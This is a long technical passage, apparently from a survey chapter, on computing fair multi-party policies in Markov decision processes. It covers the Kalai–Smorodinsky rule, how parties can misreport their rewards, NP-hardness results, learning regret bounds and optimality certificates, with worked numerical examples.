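The designers first run the planner once for each party, on that party's reward function alone and under the same safety constraint as the final policy. The value of the best policy for party $i$ is its ideal $m_i$. No run needs the result of another, so $n$ computers can finish all of them in the time of one solve. The designers then solve

$$\max_{x,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R_i(s,a) - d_i \;\ge\; t\,(m_i - d_i) \;\text{ for every party } i,$$

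together with the flow equations and the safety constraint. This is the egalitarian program with each gain measured as a fraction of the party's ideal gain, so the repeated game for the egalitarian policy works here too. A party that cannot gain at all has $m_i = d_i$, and its constraint then only stops the policy from harming it.

The number of solves grows more plainly with the number of parties under this rule than under the other three. The ideal point takes one solve per party. If no policy leaves anyone below the disagreement point, the game takes another 115 solves for ten parties to get within 0.1 of the best common fraction, for a total of 125. The total is 1,345 for a thousand parties and 1,000,691 for a million. At 2.5 seconds per solve, computing the ideal point for a million parties would take 29 days on one computer or 42 minutes on a thousand. The game's 691 rounds have to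 run one after another and would take another 29 minutes.

An error of 0.1 is sometimes too large. Every party gets at least $1/n$ of its ideal gain, as under the Nash rule, but a thousand parties with nothing in common may not be able to get much more than 0.001 of theirs. The designers would then need the linear program or far more rounds.

The designers can also reduce the number of solves. Parties with the same reward function share an ideal, so one solve is enough for all of them. If the designers already have an approximate map of a few basic rewards that covers every party, as in the clinic example, they can estimate each ideal from that map without another solve.

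A plain planner may not be enough if some policies harm other parties. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the standard definition of a party's ideal, which is the most the party could get under an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than no deal. Suppose two parties with a disagreement point of $(0,0)$ can mix policies worth $(10,-5)$, $(4,4)$ and $(0,6)$. Party 1's unrestricted ideal is 10, but party 2 would veto that policy, and the most party 1 can get without harming party 2 is 6.67. The rule selects $(4.76, 2.86)$ with the unrestricted ideal and $(4.17, 3.75)$ with the restricted one. The restricted version is easier to defend because a party's claim doesn't depend on a policy that would harm the others. But each ideal then requires a linear program with $n-1$ extra constraints, or a planner that can handle them.

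### The rule in the running example

Planning for each party alone returns P1, P2 and P3, so the ideal point is $(12,6,4)$. The program chooses a lottery over the four policies and maximises $t$ subject to

$$12p_1 + 6p_4 \ge 12t, \qquad 6p_2 + 4p_4 \ge 6t, \qquad 4p_3 + p_4 \ge 4t.$$

The best lottery uses P1, P3 and P4 with probabilities 2/19, 5/19 and 12/19. Every party gets 8/19 of its ideal gain, or about 42 per cent, and the utilities are $(5.05, 2.53, 1.68)$. No lottery can give every party a larger fraction, because all lotteries satisfy the earlier inequality $4u_1 + 3u_2 + 12u_3 \le 48$. If each party gets at least a fraction $t$ of its ideal gain, the left-hand side is at least $48t + 18t + 48t = 114t$, so $t$ cannot exceed 48/114, which is 8/19.

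| Rule | Party 1's share of its ideal | Party 2's share | Party 3's share | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12 |
| Nash | 44% | 59% | 33% | 10.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 42% | 42% | 42% | 9.26 |
| Egalitarian | 19% | 39% | 58% | 6.97 |

The egalitarian policy gives every party the same absolute gain, so party 1, which has the most to gain, gets the smallest share of its ideal gain.

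### How one party's ideal affects everyone

Near the chosen point the frontier is usually flat, so the gains there satisfy an equation $\sum_k w_k g_k = c$ with positive weights $w_k$. Writing $M_k$ for party $k$'s ideal gain $m_k - d_k$ and substituting $g_k = tM_k$ gives

$$t = \frac{c}{\sum_k w_k M_k}, \qquad s_j = \frac{w_j M_j}{\sum_k w_k M_k},$$

where $s_j$ is party $j$'s share of the sum in the denominator. If the designers overestimate $M_j$ by 1 per cent, $t$ falls by about $s_j$ per cent. Every other party loses $s_j$ per cent of its gain, while party $j$'s own gain rises by $1 - s_j$ per cent. In the running example, the shares are 42, 16 and 42 per cent.

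Suppose the planner misses P3 and the best policy it finds for party 3 is worth 3.6 instead of 4. Party 3's utility then falls by 6 per cent to 1.58, and the other two parties gain 4.4 per cent each. Gaudrie, le Riche and colleagues (2019) proved an equivalent formula in *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part*. They showed that, when all ideal gains are scaled to 1, a small error in one coordinate of a reference point changes each party's outcome by less than the error.

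Small errors in the estimated ideals therefore do limited damage, but they may be biased. A reinforcement-learning planner can miss a party's best policy but can't beat it, so it tends to underestimate the ideals, especially for parties whose goals are hard to plan for. This shifts the compromise away from those parties and toward the others.

A party also has a reason to exaggerate its ideal. If the designers asked each party for its ideal and party 3 answered 8, the common fraction would fall to 8/27 of the stated ideals. Party 3's utility would rise from 1.68 to 2.37, and the other two would each lose 30 per cent of theirs. If all three parties doubled their claims, no party's utility would change.

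The designers can prevent this by computing the ideals themselves, but they still need the parties' reward functions, which a party can misreport. A party gains nothing by doubling its whole reward function, but it can gain by understating the value of the compromise policy. If party 3 reports that P4 is worth nothing to it, the program selects P1, P3 and P4 with probabilities 1/11, 4/11 and 6/11, and party 3's true utility is exactly 2. The same lie also raises party 3's true utility from 1.33 to 2 under the Nash rule.

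Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, warn about a less obvious manipulation. A player can report the logarithm of its score, for example, which moves the compromise without changing the player's ranking of single options. Engineers can also do this by accident when they compare quantities of different kinds. The paper's remedy is to replace scores with ranks. In one two-player example with 5,000 options, the compromise was roughly the 1,200th best option for each player. Ranks are harder to manipulate, but they depend on which options the designers sample. They also discard how strongly a party prefers one option to another, which determines whether it would accept a lottery.

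### Failure with three or more parties

With two parties, the frontier is a continuous curve from party 1's best policy to party 2's best policy. Each party gets its full ideal at its own end, so somewhere in between they get equal fractions of their ideals. With three parties, the frontier is a surface, and the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point can miss it.

*An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) gives an extreme example. Three parties each get 0 if the system stays off. Policy A is worth $(0,1,1)$ to them and policy B is worth $(1,0,1)$, so the ideal point is $(1,1,1)$. A lottery that picks A with probability $a$, picks B with probability $b$, and otherwise leaves the system off gives the parties $b$, $a$ and $a+b$. These are equal only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so a rule that requires exactly equal fractions of the ideal gains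 leaves the system off, even though an even lottery over A and B is worth $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$.

The program above avoids this failure because it requires each party to get *at least* a fraction $t$, and it returns the even lottery, with $t = 0.5$. But it can still select an inefficient policy. Suppose there is also a policy C worth $(0,1,0)$. An even lottery over B and C gives every party exactly 0.5, which is the point where the line to the ideal point now leaves the achievable set. This lottery is worse for party 3 than the lottery over A and B, but both have $t = 0.5$, so the solver may return either.

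The theorem that supports the rule also fails. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two parties, theirs is the only rule with four properties:

- the outcome is efficient;
- parties in identical positions get identical outcomes;
- changing the units of utility makes no difference;
- if new options appear but the ideal point stays the same, nobody loses.

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule can combine efficiency, equal treatment and the condition on new options. In the example with only A and B, every efficient lottery gives party 3 a utility of 1. Suppose new policies let the parties reach any nonnegative utilities that are at most 1 each and at most 2 in total. The ideal point is still $(1,1,1)$, but the parties are now in identical positions, so an efficient rule that treats them equally must give each of them 2/3. Adding options therefore lowers party 3's utility from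 1 to 2/3.

### The leximin repair

Applying leximin to the fractions of ideal gains, instead of to the gains themselves, restores efficiency. With policies A, B and C, this version of the rule selects the lottery worth $(0.5,0.5,1)$. This version violates the condition on new options, since party 3 still drops from 1 to 2/3 in Roth's larger problem.

Haruo Imai published an axiomatic characterisation of the leximin version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in 1983, although Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) write in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* that none exists for three or more players. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) adapt Imai's characterisation to machine learning in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. It keeps efficiency, equal treatment and independence from units, and adds two weaker conditions. One is that removing unchosen options makes no difference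 if the ideal point stays the same. The other is that a party doesn't lose from new options that leave unchanged what the remaining parties can achieve among themselves.

Han and colleagues leave open how to compute the leximin version efficiently. When the parties can use lotteries over policies, Hartman and colleagues' procedure already does this for nonnegative gains, once the designers have divided each gain by its ideal value. The full calculation then takes $n$ optimizations to find the ideal point and $n$ successive linear programs.

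Often the designers need to solve only one linear program. The solver also returns a multiplier for each party's constraint, which measures how much that constraint limits $t$. If every multiplier is positive, all the constraints hold with equality and no other policy can make one party better off without making another worse off. In the running example the multipliers are proportional to 4, 3 and 12, so the policy needs no repair.

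### Finding the compromise without a planner

Binois and colleagues applied the rule to systems with no planner, where the only way to evaluate a design is to try it, which takes around half an hour. They chose a single compromise because the frontier excludes very few designs when there are many objectives. In their largest test, only 55 of the 400 designs they tried were worse than another design on every objective.

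Their algorithm fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to each objective. The model predicts the results of untried designs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then repeats three steps.

1. Draw many random versions of the objectives that are consistent with the results so far, and find the Kalai–Smorodinsky point of each version.
2. For each candidate design, estimate how much trying it would reduce the spread of those points.
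3. Try the design with the largest expected reduction, and update the models.

| Test | Objectives | Variables to choose | Designs tried per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test function (DTLZ2) | 4 | 5 | 70 |
| Six rotated copies of one function (Hartman) | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| Settings of an image-recognition network | 8 | 6 | 100 |
| Calibration of a model of a building's occupants | 9 | 13 | 200 |

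In the two tests with artificial functions, Binois and colleagues could compute the right answer and measure the distance from it. Their algorithm clearly beat simpler search methods, and a few runs found the exact point. On the four-objective function, an algorithm designed to cover the whole frontier was worse than random sampling at finding the compromise. When they optimised only two of the six Hartman objectives, those two improved, but the other four worsened by more on average.

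On the image-recognition network, the lowest fraction of an ideal gain improved by only around 1 per cent because of the disagreement point. There was no natural "no deal" outcome, so the researchers used the nadir, which lists the worst value of each objective anywhere on the frontier. Large networks are accurate but slow to train, so the nadir was far from any sensible design, and the algorithm used many of its trials to locate the nadir. In the building test, the estimates were most certain when the researchers fixed part of the disagreement point in advance.

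Gaudrie and colleagues point out that finding the nadir exactly requires the whole frontier, whereas the ideal point needs only one optimisation per objective. Using the nadir therefore largely removes the advantage of computing the compromise directly. Binois, Habbal and Picheny describe an easier substitute, the worst result each party gets under the policies that are best for the individual parties. The designers already have those policies from computing the ideal point, but with more than two parties the substitute can be higher or lower than the true nadir. If the present system stays in place when there is no deal, the designers can use its results instead of the nadir, and they only have to evaluate it once.

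### Relative improvement in fair learning

Han and colleagues use the same rule to train one predictor for several groups of people. The disagreement point is a baseline that predicts the average for everyone, and each group's ideal is the accuracy of the best predictor for that group alone. The rule maximises the smallest fraction of the possible improvement that any group receives. If the baseline is itself an available predictor, no group does worse than under the baseline.

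They predicted the incomes of full-time workers from the 2018 American Community Survey. For each of the 50 states, they split workers by sex or race and used one of four features (age, education, marital status or being the head of a household), which made 400 cases. In 26 per cent of the cases, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. The two groups' possible improvements were within a quarter of each other in only 27 per cent.

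The comparison was with minimax regret, which minimises the largest absolute shortfall from any group's ideal.

| Case | Minimax regret | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, age | white workers −74%, non-white workers 82% | 57% each |
| North Dakota, education | men −28%, women 58% | equal |
| Hawaii, age | white workers 78%, non-white workers 24% | equal |

A negative number means the group's predictions were worse than the baseline. In North Dakota, age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers, so minimax regret concentrated on the non-white group. The imbalance shrank when the predictor used all four features, but non-white workers still had about three times as much to gain.

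With two groups, the rule produces equal percentages by definition, so they are not a finding. The experiments do show that unequal stakes are common in real data and that a rule based on absolute amounts can then make a group worse off than doing nothing. They provide little evidence about how much computation many parties would require. With two groups the frontier is a curve, and Han and colleagues traced all of it using 10,001 settings of the weights. For nonlinear models, they instead raised the weight of whichever group had the lowest relative improvement, much as the opponent does in the repeated game, and got consistent results.

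They also proved a limit on the error from estimating everything from a finite sample. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest ideal gain of any group, because when that gain is small, a small error in the data becomes a large error in the fraction. If the smallest ideal gain halves, the designers need about four times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

Including a party with a small ideal gain can also substantially reduce what everyone else gets. Suppose a fourth party joins the running example and benefits only from a new policy, P5, which is worth 0.01 to it and nothing to the others. To give all four parties the same fraction of their ideal gains, the system has to follow P5 with probability 8/27. The first three parties' share drops from 42 to 30 per cent, and the newcomer gains 0.003. The Nash rule would give P5 a probability of one quarter. Designers who think utilities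 can be compared will see this as wasteful and may prefer the utilitarian or egalitarian rule. If utilities have no common unit, though, nobody can say that 0.01 is a small stake.

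## Conditions under which a single policy is also expensive

Finding a single policy has required little computation so far because the designers could use lotteries, knew the world model, gave each party a reward that depended only on the current state and action, and judged policies by expected utility. Dropping any one of these conditions can make the required computation very large, even if the original model is small.

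### Deterministic policies

A regulator may have good reasons to forbid lotteries. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) points out that a hospital that randomised between treatments would meet resistance and face unclear liability, because the law has no framework for random medical decisions. A self-driving car that behaves differently in identical situations is hard for pedestrians to predict, and hard to certify if certification requires reproducible behaviour. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) adds that randomness complicates debugging and that a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design.

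Without lotteries, the achievable set is no longer convex and may consist of separate points. Suppose two parties with a disagreement point of $(0,0)$ can choose among policies worth $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(4,4)$. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all select the third policy, but a planner that maximises a weighted sum never returns it. If the weights add to 1, the third policy scores 4, while one of the other two always scores at least 5. The repeated game and the Frank–Wolfe method find policies only through such a planner, so they can't find the third one.

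Without a safety constraint, the utilitarian rule is unaffected, because some deterministic policy always maximises a single summed reward. For the other three rules, the problem is NP-hard even with only two parties, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This follows from a construction by Delgrange and colleagues. Suppose a patient arrives from one of several wards, with the probability of each ward $j$ proportional to its weight $a_j$. For each ward, the policy follows either party 1's treatment protocol or party 2's, and a party's utility is the probability that the patient gets its protocol. If the weights are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the policy can give each party a utility of exactly half by following party 1's protocol for the wards with weights 5 and 8 and party 2's for the rest.

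With a hundred wards and large weights, deciding whether an even split exists is NP-hard. The smaller utility reaches 1/2, and the product reaches 1/4, only if the split is even. Both parties have an ideal of 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same result as the egalitarian rule. An algorithm that computed the right policy for any of these rules would therefore also decide whether an even split exists. If lotteries are allowed, this difficulty disappears, because the system can toss a coin in every ward.

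However, a nearly even split is easy to find. If the designers give each ward in turn to the party that is behind, the final gap is no larger than the probability of the largest ward. With many parties that value the wards differently, even a rough answer can be hard to compute. Choosing a deterministic policy is then the same problem as dividing indivisible goods among people. According to *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019), it is NP-hard to guarantee the worst-off person any fixed share above half of the best possible minimum. For the Nash rule, it is also NP-hard to come within a certain constant factor of the optimum.

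Wu and colleagues studied the related problem of finding a policy that does well even if one of its possible final rewards turns out lower than expected. If each scenario counts as a party, this is the egalitarian problem. In one of their examples, a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, while every deterministic policy has a worst case of 0. For two-step models, they found an efficient algorithm that guarantees almost a fifth of the best deterministic worst case. If many rewards can fall short and the model has more steps, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction unless P = NP, although the number of scenarios can then be extremely large.

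A safety bound makes the utilitarian rule NP-hard too. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that designers can still get as close to the optimum as they like, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the accuracy they ask for. The method adds to each state the amount of reward that the policy still has to earn, then rounds these amounts to keep their number small. This settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but it works for only one bound. With two bounds, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. A guaranteed minimum for a party counts as a bound, so it is NP-hard to find a policy that meets both a safety limit and one such guarantee.

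These results describe the worst case, and practical problems can be easier. Delgrange and colleagues wrote the search for deterministic policies as an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. They approximated the whole deterministic frontier for 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states. Many of these benchmarks had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies.

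A system that faces the same decision every day can also alternate between policies instead of choosing one at random. In the running example, the Nash lottery chooses P4 with probability 8/9 and P3 with probability 1/9. Following P3 every ninth day and P4 on the others gives the same long-run averages. The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy becomes a 19-day cycle with two days of P1, five of P3 and twelve of P4. The system then has to remember where it is in the cycle, and Delgrange and colleagues note that a deterministic policy may need arbitrarily large memory to be optimal. Alternating doesn't work for a decision that the system makes only once.

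### A rationality argument against two of the rules

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that a group shouldn't benefit from lotteries. A decision-maker who maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average of its possible outcomes, so no lottery can be better than its best outcome. An outcome that a rule selects without lotteries should therefore still be among the best when lotteries are available. Peitler calls this axiom "no benefit of randomization" and proves that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules violate it.

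Suppose two parties can each get any utility between 0 and 1, as long as at least one of them gets no more than 0.5. Without lotteries, the Nash rule selects $(1, 0.5)$ or $(0.5, 1)$, and the version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule that Peitler uses selects $(0.5, 0.5)$. With lotteries, both rules select $(0.75, 0.75)$.

The axiom and several standard conditions single out the relative utilitarian rule, which rescales each party's utility so that the disagreement point is 0 and the ideal is 1, then maximises the sum. In the running example, P4 scores $0.5 + 0.67 + 0.25 = 1.42$ and the other three policies score 1 each, so the rule selects P4. The rule needs $n$ solves for the ideal point and one more for the policy. Without a safety constraint, the last solve always has a deterministic solution, so for designers who can't use lotteries, this rule takes far less computation than the Nash or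 Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. It also doesn't depend on the units of utility.

The weakness of maximizing the sum of the parties' utilities is that it guarantees nobody a minimum. Suppose there are ten parties and each party's utility runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is its ideal. The method selects a policy that gives nine parties their ideal and the tenth nothing, which totals 9, over one that gives everyone 89 per cent of their ideal, which totals 8.9.

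The axiom is also open to dispute. If two people want the same indivisible item, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules prescribe a coin toss, which many people would find fairer than handing the item to one of them. Peitler argues that the coin toss appeals to people because it is a public procedure, breaks ties, and prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Someone who instead values an equal chance in itself will reject the axiom and can keep the Nash rule.

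Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend rescaling against the complaint that it lets a third option affect the ranking of two others. In their example, four children prefer option x to option y because x gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while a fifth child will die under x and live under y. Considering other possible outcomes, such as the death of one of the first four, shows how little those four have at stake. Peitler and Schlag conclude that a good rule should use such context.

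### Rules that count satisfied parties

Lotteries make a compromise policy easy to compute only if the rule rewards compromise smoothly, as the four rules here do. Some voting rules instead count how many parties a policy satisfies, and a mixture of two popular policies may satisfy nobody. Alamdari and colleagues studied the plurality rule, which picks a policy that is optimal for as many parties as possible. They proved that finding such a policy is NP-hard even with lotteries, and that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the highest possible count, where $n$ is the number of parties. For 10,000 parties, that is about 1 per cent.

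The difficulty depends on the parties' approval threshold. If each party approves of any policy that it prefers to at least $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of all policies, some policy always has everyone's approval. If the threshold is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. Alamdari and colleagues nevertheless computed such policies for ten parties and 243 states, using an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per party.

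### Goals that the system has to remember

Suppose a nursing robot serves 20 patients, and each patient's utility is the probability that the robot visits them at least once. The model has to record which patients the robot has already visited, because a reward for being in a patient's room would also reward repeat visits.

Forejt and colleagues handle such goals by pairing each state of the world model with the set of targets the system has reached so far. When the system first reaches a target, the target joins the set and the party with that target gets a one-off reward of 1. A party's expected total reward then equals the probability of reaching its target, so ordinary planners work again. But $n$ targets have $2^n$ possible sets, so each new party can double the size of the model. With 20 parties, each original state has up to 1,048,576 copies, and a model with 100 states can grow to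 about 105 million states.

The robot needs this memory. Suppose there are two patients, and the robot has time for two visits, each starting from the same corridor. If it remembers the first visit, it can see both patients with certainty. If its choice can depend only on where it is, the best it can do for the worse-off patient is to toss a coin each time, which reaches each patient with probability 0.75.

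No encoding can avoid the growth in every case. Delgrange and colleagues report that optimal policies for goals of this kind can need memory exponential in the number of targets. Even checking whether some policy meets a minimum probability for every target is PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. The check takes polynomial time when the number of targets is fixed, so the difficulty comes from the number of parties.

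More complicated goals can enlarge the model faster. Forejt and colleagues translate a goal such as "after every alarm, a nurse eventually comes" into a small machine that tracks progress toward it, then combine the machines with the world model. If each of 20 parties had its own three-state machine, there could be 3.5 billion combinations of machine states.

The number of copies is sometimes much smaller. If the system can reach the targets only in a fixed order, $n+1$ copies are enough. If 10,000 parties share five targets, there are only 32 sets to track. When reaching any target ends the run, as in the red-and-blue construction with the huge two-party frontier, no copies are needed.

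The discounted rewards in the earlier sections avoid this problem because they depend only on the current state and action, so one occupancy measure works for every party. Discounting alone isn't enough, because a one-off reward for a first visit would still require the copies, even if later visits counted for less. If the copies require too much computation, designers could reward every visit instead, but the robot might then keep returning to the patient nearest the charging station.

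### Fairness in what people actually receive

A policy that is fair in expectation can still be unfair in every run. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one policy gives everything to one of two users, chosen with equal probability, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. Another gives both users slightly less, say 0.45, every time. The Nash rule, applied to expected utilities, ranks the first policy higher, although it leaves one user with nothing in every run. If the designers instead apply the rule to each run's outcome and then average the results, the first policy scores 0 and the second 0.45.

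If $G$ is the vector of rewards that the parties receive in a run and $W$ is the measure of welfare, the designers now maximise $\mathbb{E}[W(G)]$ instead of $W(\mathbb{E}[G])$. The two are equal for the utilitarian rule, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Under the other rules, the best action depends on what each party has already received. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a household assistant that buys dessert and should remember whose favourite it bought last week.

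Suppose ten parties want the same item, and the system hands out one a day for ten days. A policy that takes turns gives each party exactly one. A policy with no memory of past days can do no better than pick a party at random each day, which serves all ten with probability 0.00036. Otherwise, at least one party gets nothing and the product is zero.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes ordinary planning possible again by adding the vector of accumulated rewards to the state. The planner then maximises a single reward, but on a much larger model. If each of ten parties may have collected any whole number of units from 0 to 10, there are $11^{10}$ possible vectors, so the model has about 26 billion copies of every state.

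Fan and colleagues proved that there is no efficient way around this for the Nash rule. In their construction, each action gives the next item on a list to one party. Choosing a policy is then the same problem as dividing the items among the parties, which is NP-hard even to approximate within a certain constant factor. Nothing in this environment is random. The problem is hard because half a chance of an item no longer counts as half an item, so lotteries don't make the problem easier as they do for expected utilities.

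The limit of one half from the deterministic case also applies to the egalitarian rule, and the known algorithms guarantee much less in general. The method in *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* (2009) guarantees only a fraction of the optimum that shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Its running time also grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

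Repetition often helps in practice. If the system allocates 1,000 identical items to two parties by coin toss, the unluckier party gets 487 on average, close to the 500 it would get by taking turns. When a system makes many small decisions, designers can therefore use the programs for expected utilities, which take little compute, and lose little. But repetition doesn't always remove the difficulty. *Fairness in Repeated Matching* (2025) studies how to match people with goods repeatedly so as to maximise the total value that the worst-off person receives. This is hard to approximate with only two rounds, and it remains hard with more because other people may need the goods in all the extra rounds.

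### Learning an unknown environment

If the designers don't know the transition probabilities, the system has to learn them by acting, and its mistakes reduce the parties' welfare. Researchers measure this loss as regret, which is the welfare that the best policy would have produced in each run minus the welfare that the system's policy produces, summed over $T$ runs.

Mandal and Gan compared how regret grows under different rules. Each run lasts $H$ steps, and each party can earn up to 1 per step. They proved the following bounds, which omit logarithmic factors.

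| Measure of welfare | Regret of their algorithm, at most | Regret of any algorithm in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Product of utilities (Nash) | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Smallest utility (egalitarian) | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

The regret for the Nash product grows exponentially with the number of parties, while the regret for the smallest utility doesn't depend on it. Most of this difference arises because a product of utilities can be much larger than a single utility. With ten parties and ten steps, the product can be as large as $10^{10}$, while the smallest utility is at most 10. If we divide each upper bound by the largest value its measure can take, we get $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ for the Nash product and $HS\sqrt{AT}$ for the smallest utility, so the Nash bound is then only $n$ times as large.

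Dividing by the largest possible product isn't a good solution either. If ten parties each get half of their maximum utility, the product is less than a thousandth of the largest possible, so tolerating an error of 0.1 on this scale could allow almost any policy. The geometric mean is easier to interpret, because doubling everyone's utility doubles it.

Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, found that the geometric mean is much harder to learn. They considered a system with a single state that chooses among $K$ actions in every round and sees only what its chosen action gives each party. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm has a regret of about

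$$K^{2/n}\,T^{(n-1)/n},$$

which is an average error of $(K^2/T)^{1/n}$ per round. Reducing the average error to 0.1 therefore takes about $K^2 \times 10^n$ rounds. The table shows this for four actions, next to the number of rounds when the system learns after each round what every action would have given everyone.

| Parties | Rounds if the system sees only the chosen action | Rounds if it sees all actions |
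|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 3,200 |
| 10 | 160 billion | 3,200 |

These rough figures omit constant factors, and the middle column also omits logarithmic factors. They come from upper bounds on regret, so another algorithm might need fewer rounds, but Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve the exponent of $T$ in the middle case. Halving a small error can therefore take about a thousand times as many rounds with ten parties, compared with about four times as many with two.

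The cause is again a party whose utility is near zero. Suppose that nine parties get 1 and the tenth gets $u$. The geometric mean is $u^{1/10}$, which is 0 if $u$ is 0 but 0.1 if $u$ is $10^{-10}$. To tell these cases apart, the system may have to detect a benefit that occurs once in ten billion rounds. By contrast, the product of utilities differs by only $10^{-10}$ between the two cases, and earlier researchers had found algorithms for maximizing the product with regret that grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

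If the utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round and the system sees only the results of its own actions, no algorithm can guarantee that the average error shrinks toward zero. If the system sees the results of all actions, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of about $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for any number of parties, even when the utilities change arbitrarily. An accurate world model provides this information, because the designers can use it to calculate what each action would have done for everyone. The slow rates apply to anything the model leaves out that the system has to learn by trying.

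## What the weights behind the chosen policy prove and what they predict

When none of these obstacles arises, the direct methods return both a policy and supporting weights, one number per party. A linear-programming solver returns the weights as the multipliers on the parties' constraints, the repeated game gives them as the average of the opponent's weights, and under the Nash rule each weight is 1 divided by the party's gain. A party that distrusts the designers can use the weights to check that no policy does better under the agreed rule. The weights can also be used to estimate how much would be lost under a slightly different compromise, though the estimate can be far off.

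### Checking the policy with one solve

Suppose party 3 in the running example suspects that the designers have overlooked a policy with a higher floor than the egalitarian one, which gives everyone 72/31. The designers give party 3 the weights $(1,12,18)/31$, and party 3 runs its own planner once on the reward function $(R_1+12R_2+18R_3)/31$. P1 scores 12/31, and P2, P3 and P4 all score 72/31. Since the weights add up to 1, any policy or lottery that gave every party more than 72/31 would also score more than 72/31. The highest score is 72/31, so no such policy or lottery exists.

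The same kind of check works for the other rules.

| Rule | Weights on parties 1, 2 and 3 | Highest score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1, 1, 1 | 12 | no policy has a larger total |
| Egalitarian | 1/31, 12/31, 18/31 | 72/31 | no policy has a higher floor |
| Nash | 3/16, 9/32, 3/4 | 3 | no policy has a larger product of gains |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4/114, 3/114, 12/114 | 8/19 | no policy gives everyone a larger fraction of its ideal |

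The Nash check is the Frank–Wolfe method's stopping test with the tolerance set to zero. The chosen policy is optimal if no policy scores more than $n$, which is 3 here. The Kalai–Smorodinsky check assumes the ideal point is correct, so a party that doubts the stated ideals needs one more solve to check each of them.

Approximate weights are enough for a proof. If the designers round the egalitarian weights to 0.03, 0.39 and 0.58, the highest score under those weights is 2.34, which still proves that the chosen floor of 2.32 is within 1 per cent of the best. The average weights from the repeated game also prove that its lottery is within the game's error bound of the best.

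The check rules out inefficiency only when every party's weight is positive. If the example includes the patient whom no policy helps, the egalitarian weights are $(0,0,0,1)$, and even the inefficient lottery over P1 and P2 passes. The check also can't show whether the reward functions describe what the parties want.

### Certificates that need no planner

If the planner misses a better policy, the check will wrongly support the designers' choice, so the sceptic has to trust the planner. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) write that programs that verify such models make mistakes because of programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in the outside software they rely on.

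The designers can remove the need for a planner by also publishing a number $V(s)$ for each state, chosen so that for every state $s$ and action $a$

$$V(s) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

If the sceptic multiplies each inequality by $x(s,a)$, adds them all up and applies the flow equations, most of the terms cancel. What remains holds for every policy:

$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,V(s).$$

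The sceptic therefore only has to check $SA$ inequalities, or 400 for a model with 100 states and 4 actions, and compute one sum.

The corridor from the first section is small enough to check by hand. Let $V$ be 0.857 in the left cell and 0.976 in the middle cell. For a step right, the two sides of the inequality are equal in both cells. For a step left, the right-hand side is 0.771 in the left cell and 0.792 in the middle cell, each less than $V$ in that cell. These four comparisons prove that no policy for the corridor earns a discounted total above 0.857.

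It doesn't matter how the designers found the numbers. They could be guesses from an untrusted AI model, which suits a gatekeeper built around a small, trusted checker. Minor errors also do little harm, because if the worst violation of any inequality is $e$, adding $e/(1-\gamma)$ to every $V(s)$ repairs them all and loosens the final bound by only $e$.

Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a checker for certificates of this kind and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also modified Storm, a leading verification program, to produce the certificates, and used them to confirm the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Their certificates handle one objective at a time, which is enough here because fixed weights combine the parties' rewards into one, and discounting is equivalent to ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

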